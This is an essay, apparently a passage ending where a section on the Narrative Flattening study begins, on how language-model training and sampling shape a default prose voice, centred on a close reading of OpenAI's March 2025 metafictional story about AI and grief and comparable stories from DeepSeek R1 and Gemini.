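# Can language models write fiction in a non-human voice, and does preference tuning make their prose average?

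## How a model acquires a default voice, and what an alien voice would be

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and then train it further to behave like an assistant that answers requests. People now use these assistants to write fiction, and a common complaint is that the results are competent, bland and alike. Some critics blame the later training, much of which relies on judgements of which of two answers is better. They think it turns varied human writing into something average. Some writers hope that a model could instead write in a voice no human being has.

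Both the complaint and the hope depend on how a model acquires its default voice, the style it uses when the prompt does not ask for another. The request "Write a short story about a ferryman's last day of work" can illustrate the process. Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so many of the details here come from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training.

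### What pretraining fits

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on about 5.9 trillion tokens, and then on another 100 billion that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

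A base model extends whatever document its prompt seems to belong to, so it might follow the ferryman request with a story, more writing prompts, or a forum comment about the request. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Lambert also gave the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday.

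*Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024), a New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, contains the best-known version of the claim that a program fitted to everybody's writing must write the average of it. A story of ten thousand words contains a great many choices, and a short prompt settles only a few of them, so the program has to fill in the rest. One way, Chiang writes, is "to take an average of the choices that other writers have made", which gives the least interesting choices possible. He offers this as one of several ways, a qualification that people who repeat the claim tend to drop.

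As an account of pretraining it is wrong, and the reason is in the mathematics. The quantity that pretraining reduces is the cross-entropy: the average, over all the text, of the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Ghods, Liu and colleagues, in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student class project, set the standard decomposition against Chiang's claim:

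cross-entropy = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from human text

The entropy measures how unpredictable the language itself is, and no model can change it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches those frequencies, including those of rare words.

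Suppose that in human text the words "The moon was" continue with "full" ninety times in a hundred, with "late" six times and with "salt" four times. Three models might treat the gap like this (natural logarithms, lower is better):

| Model | full | late | salt | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the human proportions | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Leans towards the common word | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
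| Treats all three alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

A model that gave "full" a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because "salt" eventually appears and the model would have given it a probability of 0. A model also can't write an average of "full", "late" and "salt", so it has to write one of them.

The frequencies also depend on the preceding text. After a page of plain realism, "salt" might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming next; after a page of surrealist verse, it might be the most likely word. This is why a base model can pick up a rare style as well as a common one, and there is some direct evidence that base models do. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave sixteen models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres. They compared each continuation with the human one on dimensions of style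 that linguists had already established, such as how narrative, involved or abstract a text is. The base models continued the passage, while the tuned models tended to summarise or rate it until the researchers instructed them to continue in the same style. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the collections of text behind the benchmark, reports that base models generally match the style of a genre better than tuned ones, though the models don't share a single "AI language".

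The argument covers only the next token, and as Ghods and colleagues concede, nobody has a good theory of what follows for a whole story. Real training also only approaches the minimum. Ghods and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo, Shang and Clavel in which even base models produced less varied text than people did. Recent base models also learn from more than human writing. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately put instructions and model-written reasoning into the last part of base training. Milička and colleagues valued an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, for this reason, and compared it to steel made before the first nuclear tests.

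### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The loss is the same as before, but the text now consists of requests and example answers, with markers showing who is speaking. The model now fits the proportions of assistant answers, a much narrower kind of writing than the web. Around 2022, according to Lambert, about ten thousand mostly human-written examples were enough. Olmo 3's "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers, used about 2.3 million, with answers written by other models. A single mathematics collection supplies a third of those examples, while two collections of ordinary chat prompts supply only 4%. If somebody in the chat data asked for a story about a ferryman, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote the story that Olmo learned to imitate.

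Then comes preference tuning, where the training signal is a comparison. Two ferryman stories answer the same request and a judge marks one as better. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to give preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes the choices in high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective, which Lambert gives, is

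expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. DPO, direct preference optimisation, dispenses with the reward model. It works on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Preference tuning changes the training objective, which matters more for fiction than the choice between RLHF and DPO. Cross-entropy penalizes a model for dropping "salt", but under a reward the word can remain likely if the judge likes it or if β is large enough to protect it. The average introduced at this stage is an average of taste. Lambert writes that these models "are trained to match the average preferences of many data labelers", and explains their long-windedness that way. Lambert's essay *Why AI writing is mid*, in the newsletter Interconnects, extends the point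 to voice. It argues that pooled preferences suppress quirks, that style competes with helpfulness and clarity for influence over the model, and that raters paid by the item have little reason to linger over a rich answer. The essay is a practitioner's opinion and reports no experiment. A small, consistent preference for familiar text could have large effects under such an objective, and a later section works through the mathematics.

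Despite the "human" in RLHF, the preferences used to tune a model don't always come from people. Nobody had to read two stories and choose between them to produce Olmo 3's preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the main parts of that data. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a tiny one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those of 23 open models. Any taste Olmo 3 acquired at this stage therefore came largely from other models, which had been through preference tuning themselves.

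The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether a sum is right or code runs, and training reinforces the answers that pass. No program can check a ferryman story this way, so for open-ended chat the Olmo team had another model, Qwen3 32B, score each answer between 0 and 1. The team also limited the amount of role-play. A draft set of about 58,000 samples from chat logs contained 1,284 appearances of one character, Natsuki, from a video game about a school literature club, so the team capped every character at ten.

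Training recipes vary, and by late 2026 some developers train several specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them all. The Olmo checkpoints are also evidence against blaming any one stage for the loss of variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) asked 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 for sixteen answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Across fifteen kinds of task, the Think models lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT, which left very little for preference tuning to remove, and they lost only another 4 points at DPO. The "Instruct" models, which answer directly and learned from a broader set of sources, lost 38% at SFT and another 23 points at DPO, ending at about the same level as the Think models. Both lines were trained by the same method but on different data,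 so the data seem to determine the stage at which variety is lost.

These stages give the model a character as well as a style. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and recorded the average internal activity of the network for each. The roles differed most along an axis with figures such as the bard and the ghost at one end and the reviewer and the consultant at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultant's end, and in two of the three models "poet" was among the roles least like it. The team found the same axis in base models, where the assistant's end is associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches rather than spiritual ones. The range from ghost to consultant therefore seems to come from human writing, with later training setting the model's place in it.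 Training also ties the models only loosely to the assistant character. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity away from the assistant's end, the models took on other identities more readily, and a harder push often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which is far from the default voice but still a human style.

### Drawing the words

A trained model gives a probability for each possible next token. To write a story, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, perhaps a thousand times for a short piece. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1, they stay the same. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text. In between, each probability p becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature.

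At a temperature of 0.6, the combined chance of the two rare words about the moon falls from 10% to less than 2%. Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to reach a set share of the total probability. With the share set at 95%, "full" now reaches it alone, so "late" and "salt" can never appear. A model may therefore have learned the human proportions perfectly and still never write the rare words. The Olmo team evaluated its finished models at this temperature and top-p. A later section covers experiments on how much variety a higher temperature restores.

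### Average, good, varied, strange

"Average prose" can mean several things, and arguments about machine fiction shift between them without saying so. It can mean the most probable text, which uses the most common word every time, such as "full" in the moon example. It can also mean typical text, which includes less common words at the usual rate. The most probable text is not typical, because if a page has fifty independent gaps like the one about the moon, a writer who follows the human proportions will choose the common word in all fifty on only about one page in two hundred. Finally, "average" can mean least varied, which describes a set of texts rather than any single text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses it in roughly this way. It finds that after a given run of three words, a simple word-sequence model built on human texts offers more different fourth words than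 one built on machine texts. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also concerns variety, and finds that stories of different kinds drift towards one pattern.

Variety is also separate from quality. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned Olmo models had lost about 63% of the base model's variety of meaning. Sixteen base-model stories amounted to about seven distinct ones, and sixteen tuned stories to fewer than three. Yet the tuned stories beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Models that had only the reinforcement stage kept nearly all the variety and won about half the time. The judge was itself a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the win rates reflect only its ratings. The sampling temperature of 0.6 was also below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, which probably understates its range. It is still hard to attribute a gap of that size to these limitations.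 The Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's, even though their content was less varied.

*Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that individual default answers get better, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs. This helps explain why developers can miss the problem. Someone who asks for a single story about a ferryman gets a decent one and has no others to compare it with.

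In tests by Ghods and colleagues, however, the sameness vanished once the model received a small amount of context, such as the opening of a human story, and random material worked about as well. They call this a cold-start problem. They warn that their results may reflect flaws in the measurements more than anything general about sameness. On bare writing prompts, the human stories were still more varied on every stylistic measure. But the idea is consistent with the mathematics, since a richer context changes the distribution the model draws from.

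Strangeness is also different from variety. A hundred good realist stories about different trades would be varied but not strange. If a model told every story in the broken speech of a giant spider, each one would be strange, but they would all sound the same. Strange writing isn't necessarily appealing either, since few readers would want more of Llama's ramble from the president to plant varieties.

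### Three tests for an alien voice

Human authors have long invented non-human speakers, and *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) surveys many of them. These examples help separate three things people mean by an alien voice.

The weakest kind of alien text is alien by narrator, which means that it presents its speaker as something other than a person. Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* is narrated by a solar-powered artificial companion who prays to the Sun to heal a sick girl. Klara describes this odd belief in courteous, ordinary English. In Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*, the mind of a warship recalls being "companionably silent" with other ships it has known for centuries. A reader can test such a passage by deleting whatever identifies the speaker and rereading it, and Leckie's could then pass for a retired naval officer's recollection.

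A text is alien by language if a reader would find its sentences foreign without knowing who speaks. The Weaver in China Miéville's *Perdido Street Station*, a spider that perceives reality as a web, talks in unbroken capitals with little punctuation: "I WILL SNIP FABRICS AND RETIE THEM". Hiroshi Yamamoto's robots in *The Stories of Ibis* barely change the grammar, but they attach complex numbers to their words for feelings, which no human speaker does, so that Love (5+7i) differs from Love (5−7i).

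The hardest test is whether the text reveals how a machine produced it. Novelists can only imagine this, as Catherynne Valente does persuasively in *Silently and Very Fast*, where the narrator is a house that divides its attention between watching its family, warming a bedroom by 2.5 degrees and simmering a soup. A passage from a language model is alien by process only if a reader could trace some feature of it to tokens, training data or sampling. Llama's ramble is dull, but it passes because the stray calendar entry is probably there because web pages contain such things. A model's fluent description of what it is like to be a model is not enough to pass, since the model could be imitating the many such descriptions that human writers have published.

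One objection to the idea of an alien voice is that any voice people can read must use human language, and so cannot be alien. Matthews comes close to this view, concluding that even authors who want to stress difference need to leave the reader "some anchors". Yamamoto's numbers are meaningful only because readers already know what "love" means. Stanisław Lem goes further in *Solaris*, where a character asks what happens if no exchange with the alien is possible.

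The objection does rule out a completely alien voice, at least one that anybody could enjoy, but it allows for degrees of strangeness. Matthews admires Miéville for moving the Weaver in and out of intelligibility. The objection is stronger for language models, because humans wrote the Weaver and every other alien in print, and a model trained on them can produce capitals and missing commas by imitation. Strange language is therefore weak evidence that a model has its own voice. Evidence about how the model produced the words is less exposed to the objection, because it depends on what caused them, and the words themselves can be ordinary.

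## An AI narrator on grief: the story OpenAI published in March 2025

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had "trained a new model that is good at creative writing". He included a story by the model and the prompt he had given it, "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that keeps reminding readers it is made up. Altman wrote that this was the first time AI writing had really struck him, and that the model got "the vibe of metafiction so right".

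The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* gives the story's length as 1,172 words. The Guardian reprinted it, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, reports that it got more than six million views on X within a week. The story is limited as evidence because the company selling the model chose it. OpenAI didn't say what the model was trained on or how it was tuned, and Altman didn't say how many other stories he had looked at before choosing this one. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026) that Altman mentioned the model only once.

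### A narrator with no kitchen

The narrator, a chatbot, begins by admitting that it has instructions. It names its heroine Mila because, in its training data, that name tends to appear near things such as poems about snow and recipes for bread. Mila has lost a man called Kai. She gives the chatbot his texts and emails so that it can answer in his manner, and this goes on for months. The narrator then says that Mila and Kai don't exist, but continues their story. Mila visits less often and eventually stops. At some point engineers retrain the network, and it loses some of its associations. Finally, the narrator describes how it would end a proper story, with rain and marigolds, and waves goodbye with "a machine-shaped hand".

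In *Episode 43* of the Project Narrative podcast, the narrative theorists Jim Phelan and Stefan Iversen (2025) divide the story into three levels. Mila and Kai are at the bottom, the chatbot addressing a "you" is in the middle, and whoever issued the instructions is at the top. Most of the sentences belong to the middle level, so the story is largely a monologue about being a language model.

In much of the monologue, the narrator describes human experiences and then denies having them. It says that if it were a proper storyteller, it would set a scene, and it suggests a kitchen untouched since winter and a mug with a hairline crack. Then it adds, "I don't have a kitchen, or a sense of smell," after the reader has already pictured the room. Later it curls its "non-fingers" around the idea of mourning, a word that names a body part while denying that the narrator has it.

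The story uses technical terms that have a second, emotional meaning. Mila's visits fall off like "an exponential decay". Grief is "a delta", the mathematical term for a difference, between the world as it was and as it is now. Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee who ran the creative writing project, admired the double meaning of "loss", which is both bereavement and the quantity that training reduces. Zvi's *They Took MY Job?* reprints Roon's comments. The narrator also repeatedly compares itself with the reader, as when it describes a blinking cursor as a placeholder "for me" and an anxious pulse "for you".

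In the most admired passage, someone retrains the narrator and removes its "spiky bits", its archaic words and a link between sorrow and the taste of metal. "They don't tell you what they take," the narrator says. One day it knows that selenium tastes of rubber bands, and the next, selenium is only an element in a table. It says that forgetting may be as close as it comes to grief.

Some of this is a fair description of a language model. Iversen thinks the narrator's line about flattening back into "probability distributions" is close to a technical account, and it fits the way these systems choose words. Other details are wrong. The narrator says it would "search millions of sentences" for one about marigolds, as a search engine might, but a model has no store of sentences to search. It says that every session begins with amnesia, yet it remembers months of Mila's visits, and Phelan objects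 that a narrator without memory couldn't tell this story. In the selenium passage, it names the very association it says it has lost, though a retrained model can't consult its earlier weights to see what has gone. The narrator also quotes a technician on the smell of the server room, and Mills replies in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* that no technician has ever said anything like that.

A human author could make all of these errors and still write a good story. They are only a reason not to read the monologue as a model's testimony about itself. The passage on retraining does resemble something real, since researchers have measured a loss of variety after pretraining. But people had been complaining about that loss online for years, and a model could have learned the complaint from them.

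The narrator has no body, but it describes grief in physical terms, as salt on the tongue, a part of the skin and a stone in a pocket. *StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI fiction, suggests that this comes from a general habit of AI fiction. It found that AI stories convey emotion through bodily sensations and metaphors 81% of the time, and name the emotion outright in only 8% of cases, against 29% for people. The narrator is less typical in addressing its reader, which *StoryScope* found AI fiction seldom does, though this is more or less expected in metafiction, which the prompt requested.

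### An instruction that Altman didn't give

The narrator lists its instructions in the first sentence, and the last of them is to be original "above all". Altman's prompt doesn't include that instruction, which Iversen considers the most interesting thing about the text. He infers that someone at OpenAI gave the model further instructions, which readers can't see, and that the story reflects those as well as Altman's prompt. Phelan suggests a simpler explanation, that a model might interpret "literary" and "metafictional" as implying originality.

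Another story written to Altman's prompt makes Iversen's inference look weak. Scale AI gave the prompt to more than a dozen models, and the narrator in the story by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also began by listing its instructions. It cited a rule that emotional resonance mattered more than plot, and announced that a "self-awareness subroutine" was now engaged. Nobody had asked Gemini for either, and a language model has no such subroutine. Evidently, a model asked for metafiction will sometimes invent a narrator that quotes its instructions, just as OpenAI's model invented Mila. Commercial models often run with hidden instructions, so Iversen may still be right about OpenAI's, but the sentence is poor evidence for it.

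### The ghosts in *Pnin*

When Mila asks whether it gets better, the chatbot tells her that grief becomes part of her skin. It says this because "a hundred thousand voices agreed", and it calls itself "a democracy of ghosts". Roon would have shared that line immediately. Iversen liked it too, as a description of a language model in which people who are no longer there vote on the next word.

The phrase "democracy of ghosts" comes from *Pnin*, Vladimir Nabokov's 1957 novel about a Russian émigré who teaches at an American college. The Nabokovian (2018) places it in the second-last paragraph of chapter 5. Pnin doesn't believe in an autocratic God, but he "did believe, dimly, in a democracy of ghosts". In the next sentence, which Ponomareva quotes in *VN's ghosts . . . and PNIN*, the souls of the dead perhaps sit in committees and attend to the fate of the living. According to a discussion archived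 by the Nabokov Society (2018), Pnin is walking under the pines after reliving the death in Buchenwald of Mira, a woman he once loved.

It is much more likely that the model borrowed "a democracy of ghosts" from Nabokov than that it produced the phrase independently. The combination of words is odd, it matches exactly, and it appears both times in a passage about the dead. The whole novel needn't have been in the training data, since critics and readers often quote the line. But nobody outside OpenAI can check that data, the phrase is only four words long, and readers find echoes easily. Holloway, the news editor of an association of self-published authors, heard Milan Kundera in the name Mila, and someone looking for Nabokov could point out that Mila is one letter away from Mira.

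If the phrase is borrowed, the narrator is wrong about where its words come from, because one novelist wrote this phrase and a hundred thousand voices didn't agree on it. The borrowing would also count against the idea that models can only produce an average of what they have read, since a rare phrase would have survived both pretraining and whatever tuning OpenAI did afterwards. Its meaning has changed, though. The ghosts in Pnin look after the living, while the chatbot's only supply the answer most of them agree on.

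Critics interpreted the borrowed phrase differently. In The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"*, Max Norman calls it a "fossil of human, and copyrighted, writing" and suggests it may be the only interesting metafictional moment in the piece. *MFA vs. LLM*, in the fiction newsletter Counter Craft, argues that nobody can call the phrase an allusion, because the program doesn't mean anything by it. Iversen enjoys the irony that a text written, by its own account, under orders to be original has a borrowed phrase as its best line.

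The phrase is still a good description of a language model. But several admirers praised it as a machine's insight into itself, when a man had written it about murdered people decades before any such machine existed. A model can therefore produce a striking sentence about its own nature without having examined that nature.

### Does the chatbot speak for itself?

Roon made the strongest claim for the story, calling it "truly *AI art*" because it tries to inhabit a machine's mind and express what goes on there. According to The Week, the novelist Jeanette Winterson, writing in the Guardian, accepted that machines don't feel but said they can be "taught what feeling feels like", and she found beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding". She prefers to think of AI as "alternative intelligence", and believes its capacity to be "other" is what the human race needs. Patrick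 McKenzie, a writer on software and finance, called the piece the first moving meditation on grief he had read by a non-human, though he also said it was just a story.

Counter Craft objects that Winterson's essay is about why AI interests her, with only one paragraph on the story itself, and suggests that she "loves the idea of loving an AI story". That seems a fair criticism of the essay, but it doesn't refute her idea, which would need a better example to support it.

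The best argument against Roon comes from Mills, a fiction writer who once ran a flash fiction review. A friend had asked Mills whether the model might be telling the truth about retraining. Mills doesn't rule out that models have an inner life, but thinks the passage fits the prompt too neatly to be a report of one. If a writer has to connect AI with grief and do it self-consciously, fine-tuning as bereavement is the obvious choice. But a grieving person asked to write about grief would also produce something that fitted the request. Mills does show that the passage would probably read like this whether or not anything lay behind it, so we can't use it to decide whether anything did.

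Other critics looked beyond the text to OpenAI and its chief executive. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in ArtReview's *Sam Altman's AI Short Story, Reviewed*, hears a self-deprecating voice that flatters human feeling to win sympathy, and connects it to a company that wants people to like its product. She adds that less than two days after the post, OpenAI wrote to the US government to defend its "freedom to learn" from copyrighted work. Iversen and Phelan use narrative theory to reach a similar conclusion. They find the story oddly purposeless, a set of metafictional moves with nothing to organise them, but they see plenty of purpose in Altman's post, in which a chief executive tells the public how a machine's story moved him, in the same month that his company closed its largest funding round yet.

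Nearly all the close readers agree about the weaknesses. Mila and Kai never seem like real people, so the reader loses nothing on learning that they don't exist. The narrator presents the prompt as a late twist, though the first sentence has already given it away. The story ends three or four times. Norman notices that "pronouns were never meant for me" comes in a paragraph whose first word is "I", and Counter Craft asks whether any other plant could replace the marigolds without loss. The journalist Max Read was milder, and thought a nineteen-year-old who had written it would deserve some credit but should be made to read real books. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called it slop and, when someone challenged him to do better, wrote his own story from the same prompt, though Roon preferred the model's.

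A few writers thought these standards were wrong. The standfirst of The Irish Times' *OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025) calls for "a new type of literacy" for machine-made stories. *LLMs and Literature*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that a text can be valuable without an author's intention, just as a sunset can be beautiful without one. That argument may well justify McKenzie's response, but it doesn't support Roon's position, because a sunset isn't expressing its interior.

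### The same prompt, other models

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, two months before Altman's post, and the model's fiction soon had admirers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave R1 Altman's prompt, and it wrote "Recursive Elegy for Miriam Voss". The blog reallyducksoup (2025) reprints that story beside OpenAI's.

R1's story follows Eleos-7, an AI that neuroscientist Miriam Voss built to analyse grief. Voss has died of a blood clot, and the AI repeatedly writes stories about her, deleting each one when she dies in it. On attempt 4,327, it mistakenly describes her eyes as "the color of a 404 page". New text appears in her voice, asking why it keeps killing her. The page splits into two windows and a command appears for Eleos to write itself into the story, which it does until its memory overflows. When it restarts, draft 4,328 is already open, and this time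 Voss's hands are typing.

The likeness is easy to see, and Gemini's version belongs to the same family.

| | OpenAI's model | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells it | A chatbot | An outside narrator who follows an AI | A chatbot, partly in log entries |
| Who is missing | Kai, from Mila's life | Miriam Voss, the AI's maker | Lena, the user's wife; in the inner story, Anya's brother David |
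| What the AI does | Imitates Kai from his messages | Simulates Voss thousands of times | Writes about "Echo", an AI that imitates David |
| How the fiction exposes itself | The narrator denies that Mila exists | The AI enters its own story | The narrator numbers the "metafiction layers" |
| Sound effects | A humming server farm | Humming servers | Humming fans |

Scale AI found the same details throughout its set of stories: blinking cursors, fingers on keyboards, empty or dimly lit rooms, and something humming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's story is a partial exception because it concentrates on the mourner, and its AI refuses to imitate the dead person's voice. The style has persisted. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) prints a story about grief in which an AI replays a recording of a lost user and his ceramic mug, then shuts itself down to the hum of its cooling units.

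In *Hydrogen jukeboxes* (2025), an essay on these stories, nostalgebraist complains that the models crowd their prose with "eyeball kicks", flashy moves that catch the attention at once. Both that term and the essay's title come from the poet Allen Ginsberg. A common kind of eyeball kick joins something abstract to something a reader can touch or taste. OpenAI's narrator compares "absence and latency" to characters drinking tea in empty kitchens. In R1's fiction, a jar of laughter shatters and pools on the floor like amber.

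One sentence of OpenAI's story crowds in too many metaphors. The prompt is a spell, the rest is scaffolding, the characters are cut from cloth, and the emotions are dyed and draped. Counter Craft groups these as metaphors of magic, building and tailoring, and would advise a student to choose one. For contrast, it quotes James Baldwin's "Sonny's Blues", which describes a man's dread as a block of ice in his belly. Baldwin develops this metaphor over several sentences, in which the ice melts, hardens and swells.

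Alexander supposes that both models learned from quick ratings by people with little literary training, and that a model trained to impress such readers will overuse a few easy effects. He compares this with a Kenyan writer's account of school composition exams, for which pupils memorised lists of impressive words and then had forty minutes to write. The comparison is good because it shows people developing a similar style under similar pressure, but his account of how these two models were trained is guesswork. OpenAI has published nothing about its model's training. DeepSeek has described R1's training, which relied heavily on problems with checkable answers and added learned preferences later.

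Whatever the cause, the story uses metaphor more often than most published short stories, which go for long stretches without one, so its prose isn't average in the ordinary sense. If raters' taste did shape this prose, it made the model's writing consistently showier than typical human writing.

### Machine voice or literary convention

Several models from rival companies can write about themselves in the same way without describing something they share. They all learned from overlapping collections of human text, in which lonely and self-doubting computers are an old tradition. Iversen and Phelan keep recognising its stock figures, the machine that knows about feeling but can't feel and the robot that learns it is only a robot. Models also learn from one another's output. The prompt limits the options too, since a metafictional story about AI almost has to have an AI that thinks about stories.

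Mills also asked R1 for stories that a good flash fiction magazine might accept, without mentioning AI. One begins with a widow-like figure called Clara, whose shadow comes loose and takes the shape of someone she has buried. In another, the story of the jar of laughter, a broom hums "Danny Boy". So the grief, the echoes, the humming and the mixture of abstract and concrete all appear even when the characters are human and the stories aren't about machines. Max Read's *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* counts such words in OpenAI's story: "quiet", "hum", "humming", "liminal", "ghosts" and two uses of "echo" in about 1,100 words.

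The narrators' shared claims about themselves therefore follow conventions, most of them human. Their crowded prose is a habit of the models, which write that way on any subject. This makes the prose better evidence that a machine wrote the story than anything the chatbot says about its weights and tokens. A commenter on Mills's essay says that anyone can recognise R1 on sight after about ten samples.

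OpenAI's story clearly has an alien voice only in the weakest of the three senses, which depends on who is supposed to be speaking. Without the servers and the training data, the narrator could be a medium or a hired letter-writer who impersonates a dead man for a woman until she stops coming. The language is ordinary lyrical English. Even the notorious Thursday that "tastes of almost-Friday" is strange in a way familiar to creative writing teachers, and Counter Craft admits that the whole piece might have passed for an undergraduate's.

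The test of process gives a less clear answer. Norman compares the story's small contradictions, such as an anxious pulse in a heart at rest, to the sixth fingers in early AI images. They may come from a system that chooses words to fit the words around them without picturing the thing described, but students make the same mistakes. The line from *Pnin* is a more likely trace of the model's process, because a reader can find a likely source for it in the training data. Human writers also repeat phrases they have forgotten reading, so even this line is only slightly strange, and in a rather disappointing way.

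The literary scholar David Rando has a more ambitious idea of what machine fiction could be. In his book *Artificial Fiction* (2026), a thought experiment, he supposes that machines can write great fiction and asks what it would reveal about the human kind. He explains in *Q&A with the author of Artificial Fiction* that critics would then have to say "human fiction" instead of just "fiction", and might come to see it as one genre among others, with its own blind spots. He draws on animal studies as well as work on AI, and imagines new kinds of realism that don't put people at the centre. He isn't predicting any of this, and says he doesn't expect a machine *Middlemarch* any time soon.

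By that standard the OpenAI story is thoroughly human fiction. Its narrator defines itself by things that people have and it lacks, such as a kitchen, a nose, fingers and a grief it can keep. It has no particular reason to mention these except that its readers have them. Iversen describes it as a program looking in a mirror so that the human reader can feel freshly human.

Mills roughly sketches how the story might have taken its premise further. Researchers can use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break up a network's internal activity into features, some of which they can label. The story would print these features alongside the text as the model produced it. A feature associated with lying would appear beside every sensory detail, and the reader would have to work out why without the narrator ever complaining that it can't smell.

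## One model's fiction measured at four stages of training

The argument over which training step narrows a model's writing goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, whether bugs are real, and kept getting the same reply, that there is no one answer and individuals must decide for themselves. The model often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an older base model, only slightly favoured 42. Its fiction was repetitive too. When Janus tried to get comic stories about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, the narrator kept leaving soon after the story began.

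Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. Less than two weeks later, Janus learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on sample answers that people rated highly. Janus had talked about the behaviour with dozens of people for months, and nobody had questioned the assumption that the model was trained with RLHF.

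*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), by another Conjecture researcher, went further. OpenAI did train the next model, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, and it had no fixation on 97. Across several prompts, the base model, davinci, didn't consistently spread its probabilities more widely than the tuned models. Even davinci left the lawyer story in six of ten attempts, and in three others it got stuck repeating itself. A commenter replied that these tests measured the wrong thing, and cited an anecdote from Janus's post in which OpenAI researchers had trained a model too hard to produce cheerful text, and every story they gave it ended up at a wedding party. The commenter pointed out that such a model might spread its probabilities over many words at every step and still always bring the story to a wedding.

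Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, compared whole stories instead, 4,374 of them from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the education, ethnicity, gender and sexuality of an imagined author. Software that grouped the stories by shared vocabulary found no clear group for most of those by the two older models. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeated the same tropes and a few names, whoever the imagined author was. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause. But text-davinci-003, one of the less repetitive models, had also gone through RLHF, so RLHF alone can't explain the difference. Hamilton didn't test a base model either.

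None of this could show which training step was responsible. Commenters pointed out that davinci wasn't the base model OpenAI had used for text-davinci-002, and nobody outside the company could compare one model before and after a single step. Olmo's saved checkpoints let anyone make that comparison.

### Three thousand New Yorker stories, cut short

*Narrative Flattening*, by Zehan Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago, studies the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo at four stages of training. The researchers gave the model at each stage the openings of human-written stories and had it write the rest. The New Yorker published 3,023 of the stories between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me A Story, a collection by 28 recruited writers who worked from prompts in workshops and revised after feedback. The last 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

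The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and sampled five continuations from each cut, at a temperature of 1.2, which favours variety. This produced nearly 70,000 continuations per checkpoint, each of which could be compared with a human ending. The four checkpoints were the base model, then the same model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The three tuned versions were instructed to continue in the same tone, style and voice, at about the length of the missing ending. The base model received only the opening.

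Li and colleagues then took three kinds of measurement, all built up from single sentences.

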